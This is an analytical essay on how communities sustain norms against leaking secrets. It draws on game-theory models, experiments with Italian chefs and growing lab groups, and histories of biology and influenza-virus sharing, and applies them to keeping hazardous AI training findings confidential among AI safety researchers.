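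As ΔR approaches R, the required δ approaches 1. With R = 10 and ΔR = 9, the required δ is 0.9, so a firm that discounts the next round to 0.9 will trade honestly only with a partner who is certain to stay. If ΔR is any higher, companies keep their methods to themselves or sell them under contract. Experts in the oil and chemical industries told von Hippel that their firms may prefer formal licences because the know-how is so valuable.

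Other findings at AI companies have a low ΔR. A company that shares a fix for a common software fault may save a rival some trouble without losing any customers. Sharing can even help the firm that shares. One of von Hippel's examples is information about safety hazards in the chemical industry, such as those of dioxin. Reputation should therefore support the exchange of purely protective findings much better than the exchange of capability-relevant ones.

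However, it is employees who hold these conversations, and an employee who gives away a method bears little of the loss. One minimill earned an extra $140 per ton because no other could roll a particular shape of steel. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting, and its sales department was furious. Von Hippel suggests that engineers may help colleagues elsewhere partly to make themselves attractive to other employers. He thinks the same motive gives them a reason to protect vital secrets, because firms don't want to hire people who betray their employers. That reason is weaker if a rival company wants to hire an engineer precisely for what she knows.

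### Leaking is a different breach from failing to reciprocate

A firm that takes a secret and gives nothing back has failed to reciprocate. A researcher who shares a cheaper training method with a friend at an AI company has more to fear from a leak than from this kind of failure. The friend may give her excellent advice in return, hope to keep exchanging ideas with her, and still tell a third person about the method.

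Failure to reciprocate is easy to spot. As von Hippel points out, someone who asks for advice tries it immediately and learns whether it works. A leak, however, happens in a conversation the victim doesn't hear. The detection rate may therefore be close to 100% for bad advice and close to zero for leaks, even between the same two people.

The temptation is different too, because a leaker gains whatever the third person offers in return. Von Hippel notes that a firm receiving know-how doesn't care who developed it, so firms can profit by quickly trading what they have learned from others. Suppose the third person offers a secret worth 10, and ignore any loss to the leaker from one more firm having the method. With no turnover, the victim would have to detect at least 28% of leaks to deter them, compared with 17% of failures to reciprocate. If a fifth of partners leave each round, the victim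 would have to detect at least 97% of leaks.

Some minimills tried to reduce the danger by trading know-how only with firms that did not compete with them, though they knew those firms might pass it on to competitors and that they couldn't prevent it. A researcher at a non-profit takes the same risk when she confides in a friend at an AI company. The two are not rivals, so ΔR between them is close to zero and they have good reason to talk freely, but the friend may also know people at competing companies.

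A firm that stops trading with a cheat limits its loss to one secret, but refusing further trade does not contain a hazardous method that has already leaked. Von Hippel's payoffs also leave out the people the method might injure, so in the model two firms will make any trade that profits them both.

### Punishment by a whole community

A leaker with many other contacts loses little when one stops confiding in them. The deterrent is much stronger if other people stop too, and economists have studied when a community of self-interested people would do this. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) showed that cooperation can last among people who keep changing partners, because cheating one person brings sanctions from others. In one of his examples, it lasts even though members know only what has happened to them personally.

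A community can punish a cheat by contagion, without knowing who cheated. Someone who meets a cheat stops cooperating with everybody. The people this person meets next also stop, and the breakdown spreads until it reaches the original cheat. Each member cooperates for fear of starting this process. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found that this can work in a large population whose members can't recognise each other. The members need not be extremely patient, and a small number of mistakes need not destroy the arrangement.

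Contagion takes longer in a bigger group. If people meet in pairs, the number who have stopped cooperating can at most double each round, so contagion needs at least five rounds to reach everyone in a group of 20 and at least eleven in a group of 2,000. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9 per round, a loss five rounds away has 59% of the weight of an immediate loss, and a loss eleven rounds away has 31%.

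The risk from hazardous findings also depends on what people do when they stop cooperating. If they stop telling each other things, the community loses useful exchange but outsiders are safe. If they decide that nobody keeps confidences any more and start repeating what they have heard, the punishment for one leak is more leaks. Small groups can avoid this because, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain in *Sustaining Cooperation*, their members can observe each other accurately and exclude only the offender. In large groups, information is poorer and cooperation may depend on contagion, where one member's defection leads others to defect.

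### Punishing people who don't punish

Members who exclude an offender may lose a useful colleague, so each would prefer to leave the job to others. Bendor and Swistak (2001), in *The Evolution of Norms*, examined how this reluctance affects a norm over time, using a model in which people copy whichever behaviour has recently earned the most.

The argument starts from a group in which nearly everybody plays "tit for tat": they cooperate at first, then copy their partner's last move. A few members are more lenient and retaliate only after two breaches in a row. As long as everyone cooperates, nobody can tell the two kinds apart. Then newcomers arrive who cheat at the first meeting and afterwards copy their partner. When a tit-for-tat player retaliates, the newcomer retaliates in turn, and the two keep taking turns cheating each other. Suppose that cheating a cooperator earns 5, mutual cooperation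 3, mutual cheating 1, and cooperating with a cheat 0. The feud then earns the tit-for-tat player an average of 2.5 per round, while a lenient player overlooks the first offence and earns 3 in every round after it. Others notice that leniency earns more and copy it, and the group loses its willingness to punish.

Bendor and Swistak proved that this problem is general. If people respond only to how a partner has treated *them*, every pattern of behaviour can be displaced under some way that people might learn from one another. To be stable however people learn, a norm must make members punish offences against others and punish anyone who fails to punish such offences. This seems to lead to an endless regress, because somebody must also punish those who tolerate the people who tolerate offenders.

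A simple rule avoids the regress. Everyone starts as a friend and becomes a foe by failing to cooperate with a friend or by cooperating with a foe. Members then need to know only who is currently a friend, which they can learn through gossip. With the payoffs above, and if members care enough about the future, rules of this kind can resist any rival behaviour once about two-thirds of the group follow them.

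In AI safety, the rule would mean that a researcher who keeps confiding in a known leaker must herself lose her colleagues' trust. Bendor and Swistak found that a fully stable norm can't exempt anyone from this scrutiny, so the rule would apply even if the leaker were her closest friend or ran the best laboratory in the field. Comedians who refuse to share a bill with a joke thief follow part of the rule. To follow all of it, they would also have to avoid other comedians who still perform with him. Communities can probably keep norms that fall short of this standard for years, because people don't always copy whoever earns the most. The result shows where a norm would come under pressure, but doesn't predict when it would collapse.

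False accusations are a particular danger because members who wrongly decide that someone leaked must also turn against everybody who stands by that person. Bendor and Swistak acknowledge that unforgiving rules cause problems when people observe each other imperfectly. They describe a stable alternative in which offenders regain their standing by accepting enough punishment to cancel what they gained. This rule can make up for a wrong between two researchers, but it doesn't help third parties whom a leaked method has put at risk.

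A stable norm may also be a bad one. Bendor and Swistak proved that groups can enforce norms that produce very little cooperation, though more cooperative norms tend to be more stable. A research community could get stuck with a rule that hides far too much, only because nobody wants to be the first to break it.

### Honest trade in an expanding world

*Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (Dixit, 2003) directly studies how growth affects honesty, using a model of traders spread out in geographic, economic or social space. Distant traders have more to offer each other, but traders mostly meet their neighbours, and news of cheating also travels mostly among neighbours. Without outside enforcement, traders are therefore honest with each other only if they are close enough, and everyone is honest only if the world is sufficiently small.

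Dixit found that once the world passes a certain size, further expansion is likely to reduce the extent of honest trade, not merely add dishonest dealings beyond it. An intuitive reason is that a cheat in a larger world has more future partners who will never hear about the offence, so even a neighbour has less power to punish. External enforcement, such as a court, becomes worth its cost only when the world is large enough, and even then a small community that governs itself may do at least as well.

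The assumptions fit AI safety research fairly well. An interpretability researcher may learn more from someone at a company with unfamiliar models than from the person at the next desk, but she will hear much less about whether that distant colleague keeps secrets. But news of broken confidences can travel further, as stories of joke theft do among comedians. Dixit's *Two-Tier Market Institutions* models a deliberate version, in which a monitor in each small market detects cheating and a small group of monitors passes the news to all the other markets. Such a network could spread a leaker's name without repeating the secret, but only if someone in the small market had noticed the leak.

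### Good intentions and the unilateralist's curse

In the models so far, people break confidences because they gain by it. Someone can also release hazardous findings because they sincerely believe it will do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed this case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They assume *n* people who all care only about the common good, and any of whom can act alone. Each person estimates the value of acting, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive.

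If the action is in fact harmful, let *p* be the probability that a given person wrongly judges it beneficial. The probability that one person refrains is 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, the probability that all *n* refrain is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the probability that at least one person acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each person judges correctly 98% of the time (*p* = 0.02), the probability of release is about 33% for 20 people and 98% for 200. Keeping it below 5% in a group of 200 would require each person to misjudge such a finding no more than about once in 3,900 times. Adding people therefore makes a release more likely, even if none of them is selfish or unusually reckless.

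Sanctions have limited power over someone who expects to save lives by publishing, but a norm can still help by changing who decides. In the model, letting only the tallest member of a group of five act works nearly as well as much more complicated methods. Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend this rule, because height is no guide to judgement and few people would accept it. The rule against passing on secrets works in a similar way, but leaves the decision to the finder. If 200 people hear about a training method in confidence and all leave the decision to the researcher who found it, the chance of release falls from 98% to 2%. If one in ten of them ignores the rule, about twenty people decide for themselves, and the chance is roughly a third. People who discover the method independently add to the risk, since they have made no promise to keep it secret.

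The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that in most areas the benefits of unilateral action far outweigh its costs. Where special caution makes sense, as with weapons technology, the post maintains that people already understand the harms and that well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the danger. Bostrom and colleagues accept that much progress came from dissidents, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, presumably against the wishes of most colleagues with access. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset excessive deference to authority. The post's argument about weapons doesn't fit capability-relevant findings very well, because safety researchers still disagree about how harmful these are, and wide disagreement produces the curse.

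### Correlated judgements and consultation

A stronger objection is that the errors are not independent, because researchers who read the same papers and trained under the same mentors tend to make the same mistakes. In a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) concede that real people's information is not independent.

The chance of release can be much lower if people tend to misjudge the same findings. Suppose that everybody recognises nine out of ten dangerous findings as dangerous, but the tenth looks harmless enough that each person has a 20% chance of misjudging it. The average error rate is still 2%. If 20 people decide separately, at least one will almost certainly release the tenth finding, so the overall chance of release is about 10%, and it is still about 10% with 200 people. For a given average error rate, the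 formula with independent errors is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

However, growth may reduce the correlation between members' errors, because a community that recruits from universities, companies and other countries gains people who don't share its habits of thought. That helps if members discuss their views before anyone acts, but if each acts alone, their more independent errors bring the risk closer to the formula's estimate.

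*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, another forum post, argues that the curse weakens if people take others' behaviour into account. Someone who knows that fifty colleagues have had the same finding for a year and kept quiet has good reason to doubt that she should publish. A commenter replied that this is one of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues propose, so it supports their argument more than it refutes it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the adjustment for a case where good and bad initiatives are equally common, and people's errors are typically as large as the real differences in value. A person acting alone can then go ahead on any positive estimate, but each of four people who can act should go ahead only if her estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. However, a researcher with a secret finding usually doesn't know how many others have made it, because those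 who decided to keep quiet have told nobody.

Direct consultation is more effective. If each of 200 people who know a secret consulted two of the others and released it only when a majority of the three agreed, the probability of release would fall from 98% to about 21%, provided the groups of three judged independently. The gain shrinks if some colleagues share the same blind spot and disappears if most do.

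Consultation is safe only among people who already know the secret. A researcher who alone knows a dangerous method can't get informed advice about it without telling someone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest in the earlier version that she could instead imagine what a majority would decide if they knew what she knows. This keeps the method secret, but she has to guess how others would judge, and she may overestimate how much they agree with her. Asking ten colleagues would get her better advice, but ten more people could then release the method.

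## Experiments on punishment, trust and group growth

The models rest on assumptions about how people respond to breaches, departures and newcomers. Researchers can test such assumptions in experiments by changing one condition, such as a violator's reputation or how fast newcomers arrive, and keeping the rest the same. Some experimenters asked professionals what they would do in an imagined case. Others paid students to play games in which each player's earnings depended on what the others did.

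### What Italian chefs say they would share

The management scholars Giada Di Stefano, Andrew King and Gianmario Verona ran scenario experiments with chefs listed in the Italian Michelin Guide. The chefs read about an imaginary situation, whose details varied between versions, and said how they would act. Eight chefs in Milan helped make the scenarios realistic. They described the same three norms that Fauchart and von Hippel had found in France, including the rule against passing on information.

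For *Kitchen confidential?* (2013), researchers approached the head chefs of 2,529 restaurants. Tuck School of Business' *How Italian Chefs Share Knowledge* reports a response rate of 21.1% and 492 complete surveys. Chefs were more willing to share with colleagues whom they expected to follow the norms. They trusted colleagues with good reputations, who had less need to steal and more to offer in return, and colleagues whose behaviour they could easily observe. They were less willing to share with competitors.

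Sharing depended on more than expected compliance with the norms. Some chefs protected themselves by refusing to share, and *Kitchen confidential?* concludes that norms do not completely replace other ways of guarding knowledge. The value of the secret also matters. Bocconi University's *Revealing Secret Recipes* contrasts a very innovative chef, whose recipe loses value if copied, with two chefs who want to promote the same style of cooking and both gain by sharing. This fits von Hippel's model, in which trade stops once exclusive possession is valuable enough.

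A chef on the same street is easy to watch but may also be a direct competitor. *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth?* (Di Stefano, King and Verona, 2016) found that chefs expected nearby colleagues to comply better with norms, and that this expectation explained the link between proximity and willingness to share. That explanation is harder to prove than the link itself, because an experimenter can vary where an imaginary colleague works but cannot directly control what a chef believes about him. Proximity may also reveal less in AI research, because companies don't display their work publicly as restaurants do with their menus.

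### Punishing well-reputed colleagues

For *Sanctioning in the Wild* (2015), the same researchers interviewed 23 chefs and then tested their hypotheses on 534 complete surveys. As in France, chefs punished violators by gossiping about them and refusing to share with them again. They also stopped helping violators who were short of ingredients or staff.

Todesco reports in *Crime and Punishment in Gourmet Cuisine Kitchens* that chefs were 17.2% less likely to punish a violator with a good reputation and 18.4% more likely to punish one who worked nearby. Todesco doesn't say whether these figures are relative changes or percentage points. If chefs would punish an ordinary violator half the time, a relative fall of 17.2% would lower the rate to about 41%, and a fall of 17.2 percentage points would lower it to about 33%. Either way, a good reputation gives violators some protection, but chefs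 still punish some of them.

Chefs with good reputations therefore hear more secrets and are less likely to be punished for repeating them. If AI researchers behave similarly, someone with a cheaper training method will be most inclined to confide in an eminent scientist, whom others would hesitate to punish for passing it on.

Reactions also depended on the kind of knowledge involved. Severe violations made some chefs react in anger without considering the costs, especially when someone copied a signature dish. They reacted less strongly to violations involving cooking techniques, which most customers and critics never see. A training method is similar to a cooking technique in that most outsiders never see it.

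The chefs' willingness to share was also 18.2% lower in answers that showed an above-median inclination to punish, though Todesco again does not say whether this is a relative difference or percentage points. Di Stefano and colleagues think that people prefer not to share when they know a breach would provoke them into a punishment that also hurts them. Some chefs may also simply be more suspicious than others, and so both less willing to share and quicker to punish. If the researchers' interpretation is right, a community that demands more punishment may have fewer leaks partly because its members share less with each other.

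All these answers were hypothetical. A chef loses nothing by writing that he would stop helping a famous colleague, so real punishment may be rarer, although anger at a real theft could also make it more common. Comparisons between scenarios are more reliable than overall levels, because a respondent who exaggerates probably does so in every scenario. The 2013 and 2015 papers also probably used the same survey, so the three papers provide less independent evidence than three separate studies would. A 21.1% response from 2,529 restaurants is 534 replies, and *Sanctioning in the Wild* used the same number of surveys.

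### Why people hesitate to accuse

Punishing someone can harm the punisher's own standing. Chefs told the researchers that colleagues might see a sanction as an offence in itself, although theory predicts that the community should approve of it. Gossip carries a similar risk. NEOMA Business School describes a study in which employees of American companies imagined or recalled hearing negative gossip. They blamed the person who passed it on, especially if the motive seemed selfish, and some responded by excluding the gossiper or obstructing their career. A researcher who warns colleagues about a leaker may therefore damage her own reputation.

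People also cooperate less when punishers have something to gain. *When Punishers Profit, People are More Likely to Break the Rules* (2025) describes economic experiments by Tage Rai and Raihan Alam with more than 4,000 participants. When punishers received a bonus for penalising rule-breakers, people cooperated much less and were less likely to cooperate from the start. The experimenters set these bonuses, but people in AI research could also suspect a punisher's motives. If an employee of one company accuses a competitor's researcher of spreading a hazardous method, listeners may wonder whether the accuser cares about the hazard or about the competition.

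These results complicate Bendor and Swistak's rule that members must also punish those who fail to punish, because people who doubt a punisher's motives may stop cooperating instead of joining in the punishment. None of these studies varied group size, so they do not show whether gossip becomes less effective as a community grows.

### Loyalty inside an organisation

Employees who know a secret may feel more loyal to a friend at another organisation than to their own colleagues. Giada Di Stefano and Maria Rita Micheli studied this problem at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for *To Stem the Tide*. Two large teams there, ATLAS and CMS, search for the same phenomena independently so that each can check the other's discoveries. In interviews, ATLAS physicists seemed to identify more with their organisation and keep its knowledge inside, while CMS physicists seemed to compete more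 with each other and were more willing to share knowledge with members of ATLAS.

ATLAS and CMS may differ in other ways, so the researchers also ran an experiment on more than 500 CERN physicists and two more on about 400 people recruited online. Mao reports in *A Competitive Working Environment May Prompt Knowledge Leaks* that people were more willing to share with colleagues if they felt they were an integral part of the organisation. If the organisation encouraged them to outperform their colleagues, they preferred to tell someone at a competitor. An AI company that ranks its researchers against each other might therefore encourage leaks even if its contracts forbid them.

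According to Bocconi University's summary of the study, organisations can limit such leaks through how they design jobs and socialise members, even where the general climate is poor. But a loyal engineer might still help her own company use a hazardous method.

### Growing a group from two to twelve

Laboratory games offer a more direct test of growth. For *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), the economist Roberto Weber used a game in which a group does only as well as its least ambitious member. Each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. If *c* is a player's own choice and *m* is the lowest choice in the group, Weber's payoffs in dollars follow the formula

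0.20 + 0.20*m* − 0.10*c*

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 90 cents. If one person chooses 1, that person earns 30 cents and everyone who chose 7 loses 30 cents. Nobody can gain by choosing less than the rest, so the main reason to choose a low number is fear that somebody else will.

In earlier experiments, 86% of pairs had settled on 7 by the fifth round, but all fourteen groups of eight or more had fallen to 1. Weber tested whether a large group could do better if it started small. Some groups had twelve players from the beginning, while others started with two and usually added one at a time, on a schedule everyone knew. In nine of these growing groups, newcomers saw the lowest choice from every earlier round. In the other three, newcomers waited in another room and saw nothing.

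| How the group reached twelve players | Number of groups | Lowest choice in the fourth round with twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Started with twelve | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew from two, newcomers saw the history | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew from two, newcomers did not see the history | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

Slow growth alone did not help. Without the history, at least six of the ten newcomers in each group began below 7, and every group had collapsed to 1 by the time it had eight members. With the history, some groups stayed at 7 up to twelve players, while others collapsed.

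The statistical evidence is weak because there were few groups. Counting each group as one observation, Weber obtained one-sided p-values below 0.1 for the comparison with groups that started large and below 0.07 for the comparison with uninformed newcomers. The successes are more convincing because every large group in the earlier experiments collapsed. Growth was still risky, however. Of the 34 times a group's lowest choice fell, 24 were in rounds when somebody joined.

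In one group, players came to expect the lowest choice to drop by one whenever a newcomer arrived, and several lowered their own choices in advance. Their expectation that growth would damage cooperation therefore helped cause the damage. Weber also describes a follow-up in which a participant acting as manager decided how fast to add players. All four managers added players too fast at first. Two started again, added players more slowly, and reached twelve players with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

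The game resembles secrecy in that a single careless person can spoil everybody's effort. But it has no equivalent of the temptation to leak, since a player who undercuts a successful group also loses money. The experimenter also wrote the lowest choice on a board after each round, whereas a research community has no such public record. Its successes are findings that stayed private, so it can hardly list them to prove its good record to newcomers.

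### When selfishness pays

Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, added the missing incentive to free-ride. In each round of their game, players received 20 units of money and decided how many to put into a common pot. In a group of six, the experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each unit contributed returned two units to the group but only a third of a unit to the contributor. The group therefore earned the most if everyone contributed all their money, but each player earned more by contributing nothing.

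The researchers recruited 252 students and divided them into sets of six. After an opening round, the two highest contributors in each set formed one group and the other four formed another. The pairs cooperated well over the next ten rounds, contributing an average of about 16 units per person, while the groups of four contributed about 5. The four then joined the pair, all at once in some sets and one every second round in others. Everybody could see both groups' average contributions but not individual contributions.

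| Average contribution to the cooperative group's pot | One newcomer at a time | All four at once | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 12–14, after the announcement but before anyone moved | 15.5 | 10.0 | 0.06 |
| Rounds 21–26, with all six together | 9.7 | 5.7 | 0.07 |
| Rounds 27–36 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

In rounds 21–26, contributions were about 70% higher in groups that had grown slowly than in groups that had grown quickly. The fast-growing groups had averaged only 6.0 in their first six rounds together, before round 21, so the gap probably wasn't due to cooperation wearing down over those rounds alone. Newcomers gave almost twice as much when they had arrived one by one. Cooperation still declined under both arrangements, so slow growth only delayed the decline.

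Most of the difference among the original members appeared before any newcomer arrived. Those who learned that four people would soon join cut their contributions immediately. Many people in such games cooperate only as long as they think others will. The same could happen in AI safety if established researchers expect newcomers to talk freely and see less point in keeping quiet themselves.

In these experiments, groups of the same final size did well or badly depending on how quickly they had grown and what newcomers knew about the past. The speed of growth and the induction of newcomers may therefore matter more than size. But the groups had only six or twelve members, who received exact reports on how the group was doing, so the experiments are only weak evidence that this holds for a community of thousands. *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing groups*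 tests a stricter form of induction, an entry exam, alongside a limit of one newcomer per round, and describes such restrictions as effective.

Groups may also restrict entry too much. In a third version of their experiment, Ranehill and colleagues let members of the cooperative group vote on how many people to admit. The groups reached an average of only 4.3 members, and just three of fourteen admitted everyone. Recent newcomers were the most reluctant, voting for further entry 16% of the time, compared with 41% for original members. The groups cooperated well but earned about as little as those that had grown too fast, because they stayed small and larger groups made better use of the pot. By contrast, *Efficient Large-Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation* reports that in a game with no temptation to cheat, large, efficient groups formed in most cases when members could leave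 or merge with others. Groups that had started well set a norm of full effort and eventually won over the doubters.

The stakes were small in all these games. Weber's players could earn at most 90 cents in a round, and Ranehill and colleagues paid about 50 Swiss francs for two hours. Leaking a training method could bring someone a much better job, and a student who resists keeping a few francs might still leak the method for that job. Selfish players also took money only from people in their own group, so the games cannot show how people behave when cooperation within the group harms strangers, or when a breach harms only strangers.

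### Replacing members while the group stays the same size

Turnover weakened cooperation in the models, but Duffy and Lafky (2015), in *Birth, death and public good provision*, found that it can also slow a decline in cooperation. Their 152 students played in groups of four, and each student received 100 tokens per round. A token was worth 10 cents to a player who kept it, or 4 cents to every member of the group if the player contributed it. Some groups kept the same members for twelve rounds. In the others, which ran for 36 rounds, a newcomer replaced one member every three rounds, and no student played more than twelve rounds.

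The share of tokens that players contributed fell by about 2.9 percentage points per round in the fixed groups and by about 0.7 in the groups with turnover. The average over all rounds was similar, at 22.5% in fixed groups and 26.5% with turnover, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But the groups with turnover maintained their average for three times as long.

Newcomers contributed generously no matter when they joined. They expected the group to contribute about half its tokens, and nobody told them that it had been contributing less. In Weber's experiment, groups failed when newcomers didn't know their history. The results probably differ because Weber's newcomers hadn't seen the group succeed, while Duffy and Lafky's hadn't seen contributions decline. Telling newcomers about a group's past should therefore help most if the group has behaved well. A community with a history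 of leaks might do better to teach its rules than to emphasize how often people have broken them, though hiding the breaches would make it harder to avoid known leakers.

The newcomers' generosity was only part of the explanation, because individual players also reduced their contributions more slowly in groups with turnover. Players still contributed more than the rest of their group in their first two rounds and less in their last three. This provides some of the evidence about people who leave that the studies of chefs and comedians lacked, and it suggests that a researcher who plans to leave the field may be less careful with its secrets than one who has just joined.

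The experiment doesn't account for the knowledge people keep when they leave a group. A student who left could no longer affect the group, but a researcher who changes jobs still knows what her old colleagues told her. Fifteen students passed through each four-person group that had turnover. If the group had shared a secret with every newcomer, fifteen people would have known it by the end, eleven of them former members. If each person independently had a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to release it, the probability of release would be about 8% with four people and 26% with fifteen.

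## Sharing norms in communities that grew or became commercial

The growth experiments lasted a few hours and involved groups of at most twelve people. Scientists, traders and internet volunteers have kept up norms about sharing for much longer, while their communities grew and some members began to make money from what they knew. These histories are harder to interpret because several things changed at once. Most of the norms also called for openness, so people usually broke them by keeping something back, which is what a norm about hazardous findings requires.

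### American biology after 1980

Academic scientists have traditionally expected each other to publish their findings for anyone to use. The sociologist Robert Merton called this norm "communism", because a discovery belongs to the whole scientific community and the discoverer keeps only the right to recognition. Before 1980, American universities normally released results without patenting them. They received fewer than 250 US patents a year, according to the National Academies' *Large-Scale Biomedical Science*.

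In 1980 Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, which made it easier for universities to own federally funded inventions and license them exclusively to companies. Court decisions also encouraged universities to patent biotechnology. Rai (1999), in *Regulating Scientific Research*, argued that the norms of basic biology had until then discouraged scientists from claiming property in their discoveries. The legal change set off a cascade of selfish behaviour, and property claims largely replaced the old norms. Such a cascade can move quickly because each scientist who withholds something gives colleagues a reason to doubt that others will share in return. Rai and Eisenberg (2003), in *Bayh-Dole Reform and the Progress of Biomedicine*, still thought that the culture of open science had "eroded considerably" over the previous quarter-century.

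Universities became more commercial. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) reports that universities received 434 patents in 1983 and 3,259 in 2003, and that their annual licensing income rose from about $200 million in 1991 to $1.3 billion in 2003. Industry's share of university research funding grew from under 3% to a peak of just over 7%, then fell to about 5% in 2004. But these figures don't show how many scientists stopped sharing, because a biologist can patent a method and still explain it to anyone who asks.

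The legal scholar Scott Kieff disputed Rai's history. He argued that biologists may have wanted patents before 1980 but not sought them because the courts were hostile, so the small number of patents is weak evidence of a norm. Kieff (2001), in *Facilitating Scientific Research*, also argued that the norms of science had broken down long before, partly because of growth. He drew on Jerome Ravetz's account of science after the Second World War, in which research came to depend on large sums from government and industry, the number of scientists rose suddenly, and a few prestigious people and institutions gained control over recognition. In his hypothetical example, a junior scientist drops a promising theory because a famous scientist who opposes it sits on the committees that decide on grants, publications and promotions.

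Kieff's argument is relevant because it describes a community whose norms weakened as it grew, before its members could profit much from patents. But he was defending patents, which he thought brought biology resources it needed, and one imagined career is weak evidence. The new scientists and the new money also arrived together, so his account doesn't separate the effect of growth from the effect of money.

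### What surveys of scientists found

Hong and Walsh compared two surveys of experimental biologists, mathematicians and physicists, carried out about 30 years apart, to test whether scientists had become more secretive. Secrecy had increased, especially in experimental biology. In 1998 only 13% of experimental biologists felt safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work.

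This fits Rai's account, but two surveys cannot show when the change happened or whether it came as a cascade. The likely causes fit her account less well. In the later survey, secrecy was most closely related to the fear that a competitor would publish first. Scientists with industry funding were more secretive, while those who collaborated with industry were less so. Patenting was correlated with secrecy among mathematicians and physicists, but not among experimental biologists, whose secrecy had risen most. These are correlations, and secretive people may be more likely to seek certain kinds of funding. Still, they make it hard to attribute most of the change in biology to patents.

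Growth may have increased secrecy by increasing competition. Hong and Walsh point out that the number of researchers competing for recognition grew faster than the number of prestigious posts and prizes. Competition had made scientists secretive long before this growth. In the seventeenth century, Galileo announced an observation of Saturn as an anagram, which let him claim priority without telling his rivals what he had seen.

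Other researchers have measured how often scientists withhold data or materials:

| Source | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues' survey of 2000 | Scientists who had withheld data in some form in the past three years | 44% of geneticists, 32% of other life scientists |
| *Mine, Yours, Ours?* | Published datasets on human genetic variation | Authors did not share 23.2% immediately and still withheld 16.6% after repeated requests |
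| *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request* | Requests to authors in several disciplines | Authors supplied data in 39.4% of cases and declined in 19.4% |

*Codifying Collegiality* (Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell, 2014) measured the share of scientists who had refused to share at least once in three years, including those who shared at all other times. *Mine, Yours, Ours?* instead counted datasets, which helps explain its lower figures. In *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, researchers obtained data for 56.0% of newer papers but only 29.4% of older ones. This need not mean the norm had strengthened, since scientists may have lost their files or changed jobs after publishing the older papers. The studies measured different things in different fields, so they cannot be combined into a trend, but they do show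 that many scientists fail to follow a norm that most of them endorse.

Requests for data also show that the same norm can work very differently in different groups of scientists. *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* describes an experiment that requested data from scientists who had published in leading journals, and 54% of them replied. An earlier study it cites found that authors in another group of journals ignored 86% of requests.

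### Rules from funders and journals

Some funders and journals responded by requiring scientists to share. From 2003, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked anyone applying for a grant above $500,000 a year to include a plan for sharing data. In 2013, Pham-Kanter and colleagues surveyed life scientists to find out whether such rules had worked. Of those eligible, 1,165 (41%) responded.

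Sixty-five percent of respondents said that NIH policies had encouraged sharing. Almost as many cited informal influences, with 58% naming the practices of their advisors and 51% the norms of their field. Only 35% cited journals' policies. A minority said that commercial rules had discouraged them from sharing. A fifth said this of their universities' agreements on transferring research materials, and a quarter said it of other technology transfer policies.

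When a journal required it, 89% of the scientists said they always submitted their data as an online supplement, and 83% said they always deposited biological materials with a third party. These are self-reports, so the true rates may be lower. Yet the scientists also reported few sanctions, formal or informal, for people who did not comply. A journal can make submission of the data a condition of publication, so colleagues have less need to enforce the rule themselves. The NIH also gave some geneticists a reason to cooperate. If they deposited data from studies of the whole genome, only they and their collaborators could publish from it for twelve months, and 77% submitted a first paper in that time.

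### Where academic and commercial research meet

*User Innovator Community Norms* (Strandburg, 2009) helps explain why commerce damaged some kinds of sharing more than others. Patents mattered less than many scholars had feared, because scientists in universities and companies routinely ignored patents on tools they could make in their own labs. Sharing physical materials, such as cell lines, caused more trouble, particularly between academic and commercial researchers.

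A scientist who owns the only sample of a cell line can refuse to send it, but cannot easily stop others from using a technique they already understand. The cheaper training method is more like the technique, because once a friend at an AI company knows the idea, the person who found it has nothing left to withhold.

Strandburg also distinguishes ordinary research tools from dual-purpose ones. A genetic test may be useful both in the laboratory and as a medical product, so its inventor gives up possible sales by sharing it. She suggests that some sharing norms may survive only if academic and industrial uses stay separate. That separation is difficult in AI, because safety researchers often need AI companies' models and the companies can use many of their findings directly.

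### Sixty years of sharing influenza viruses

Influenza researchers kept up informal sharing for decades, even though lives depended on it. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a global network of laboratories that collect virus samples, watch for new strains and choose the strains for vaccines. Kapczynski studied this network in *Order Without Intellectual Property Law*, using about three dozen interviews as well as archives, patents and publication records. The network cost an estimated $56 million a year, and governments provided most of the money.

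Until the 2000s the network had very few formal rules. Its scientists expected each other to share viruses and information quickly and credit the laboratories that had collected the samples. They described their motives as public health, curiosity and recognition, and many knew each other personally. They also complained about people who didn't contribute. In 1952 a leading British scientist wrote in a report to all member laboratories that the United States had sent almost no material, and underlined the sentence. The coordinator in Geneva asked him to remove it, because participation was voluntary and the network needed the Americans' goodwill.

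Informal sanctions worked poorly for less powerful members. A scientist in Madagascar found that others had published his laboratory's data without credit. He stopped working with them but had no effective way to punish them. The laboratories also could not tell who was seeking patents on work related to the network. Some members suspected colleagues of making large profits or selling viruses to industry, but Kapczynski found no evidence of either.

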